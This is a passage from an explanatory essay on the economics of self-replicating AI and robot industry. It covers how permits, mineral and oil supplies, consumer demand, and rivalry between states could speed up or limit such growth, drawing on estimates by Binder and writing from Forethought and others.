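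How permits affect growth depends on what needs approval. If a regulator has to approve a design only once, as with a new model of car, the wait delays the start, but the machines can then multiply freely. If each new factory has to wait for approval after its builders have paid for it, every doubling takes longer. By the earlier equation for construction delays, an industry that would double in ten months takes 22 months to double if each new factory stands idle for two years. Investors could avoid most of that slowdown by applying for permits before they spent much money, but they would have to apply for several times as many sites as they currently needed.

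A fixed number of permits would be a more serious obstacle. If an agency could approve only 200 factories a year, a country with 1,000 factories could grow by at most 20% in a year, and one with 10,000 by only 2%. Growth would become linear, as it does when outside suppliers can provide only a fixed number of chips a year. AI could help officials process applications faster, but not where the law requires a public hearing or a human decision. *The Industrial Explosion* concedes that even its first stage, in which AI directs human workers, could be quick in principle but would depend in practice on regulation and on how readily people adapted.

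Binder's estimates already include much of the cost of today's rules, because they use data from factories that had to comply with them. Forethought, introducing an interview with him, says roughly annual doubling is possible even under heavy regulation. But compliance costs don't measure the time spent waiting for permission, and new rules for replicating machines might be much stricter than those for ordinary factories.

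Universality would also create legal problems. According to the Foresight Institute post that compared universal constructors with specialised mills, even under current law a universal molecular constructor would need a separate licence for every regulated substance it could make. Those substances would presumably include medicines, explosives and poisons. The post predicted that nobody would sell such machines on the street, and suggested that a specialised AI would instead run each household's machine and help people make safe products.

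A manufacturer could also avoid most of the licences by locking a machine so it ran only approved programs. The locked machine would no longer be universal in practice, but it could still make houses and furniture. A factory that made only robots and solar panels would need few of these licences. Rules about dangerous substances would therefore delay universal constructors in homes much more than they would slow the growth of replicating industry.

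### Raw materials

Binder's reply to worries about raw materials is that mining is only about 1% of output, so that even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he checks this metal by metal. Iron and aluminium are plentiful. Copper is a harder case, because the ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Halving the grade doubles the amount of rock that a mine has to process, so he assumes that the equipment needed per tonne of copper rises in proportion:

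equipment needed relative to today = 0.5%/grade of the ore.

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would mean mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that the ore grade would then fall to about 0.37%, and each tonne of copper would require about a third more equipment to mine. In an economy ten times as large as today's, the grade would be about 0.15%, and each tonne would require more than three times as much equipment as it does today. Below about 0.1%, the copper is bound within ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy.

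Manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium before then. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Binder finds that scarcer minerals would lower growth from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by only about a week. He may have missed some less common metals. A commenter calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces, and gold is fairly important in electronics.

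Oil would run short before metals. Binder estimates that building four times today's stock of capital would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one year to double, so the choice of energy matters far more than the supply of metals.

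Davidson and Hadshar also argue that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or improved their mining. They note that the human body shows that something as capable as a humanoid robot can consist mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. The historical record is reassuring, but it comes from economies that took decades to double, which gave people time to find substitutes.

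The transition would not need a vast increase in materials. If replicating machines go from a thousandth of all output to half of it while the rest of the economy stays the same size, total output only doubles. Shortages that appear at ten times today's output would come too late to make the transition gradual. The main problem during the transition would be how quickly people could open new mines.

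### Who would buy it all?

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. The commenter argued that everything the economy makes is ultimately for a person who wants it, so as long as people stay in control, growth can't outpace their wish for more things. Another commenter replied that if someone built automated factories on an alien planet, growth there wouldn't depend on whether the local animals wanted the products. The first commenter repeated the condition that people stay in control, and the second answered that people could still have arms races or try to remake the world to fit an ideology. The first commenter thought these scenarios were too specific to be the normal course of an economy.

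Consumers would eventually have enough of most goods, but that point is some way off. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Total output would have to double more than three times to reach that level, but only once for replicating industry to grow from a thousandth of output to half. Demand is therefore more likely to limit how large a replicating industry becomes than how suddenly it arrives.

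Adoption would also depend on whether people could pay. A third commenter feared that robots would push down wages while the boom pushed up the prices of energy and raw materials. Binder also expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted, though. If wages fell later, sales to ordinary households would depend on how widely people shared in the profits, or on what governments gave them. Otherwise most of the output would go to the machines' owners and to the state, whose demand for weapons or prestige projects has no obvious limit.

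### Competition between states

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the spread of robots, but he doubts it could stop them. If one American state banned them, factories would move to another. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both banned them, they would have to keep every other country from developing or importing robots, and the temptation to use them would never go away.

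When growth compounds, a country that holds back falls behind unusually fast. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. Reinvesting less has a similar effect. In Binder's example, two countries of equal size would each grow their output at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

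Countries have sometimes passed up a useful technology that their rivals adopted. Much of Europe has grown almost no genetically modified crops, and Germany closed its nuclear power stations. But those choices didn't leave a country with half its rival's output within two years, as refusing self-replicating machines could. An agreement among a few governments to hold back might last longer if they controlled something the machines couldn't yet make, such as the most advanced chips. It would mainly delay the start. AI and robots would probably keep improving in the meantime, so growth might be faster once it began.

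In their Forethought conversation, Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and that such a state could expand its industry fastest even if another country reached human-level AI first. One plausible reason is that authoritarian states can hold down consumption more easily, which leaves more output to reinvest. They can also overrule landowners and speed up permits. But democracies have done similar things in wartime, so the advantage may depend on how threatened democracies feel.

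Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that any one country would stay far ahead. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be outside any country that led in AI. American AI companies, for instance, would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. Countries that are behind can also copy what the leader had to invent. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. RAND describes a similar view, in which early leads erode as rivals invest and imitate, and the main uncertainty is how quickly that happens.

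Replicating machines would be especially hard to keep within one country, because another country that bought or stole a single self-replicating factory could use it to build more and start its own industry. If the factories still needed imported chips, the countries that made the chips could slow that industry by refusing to sell them.
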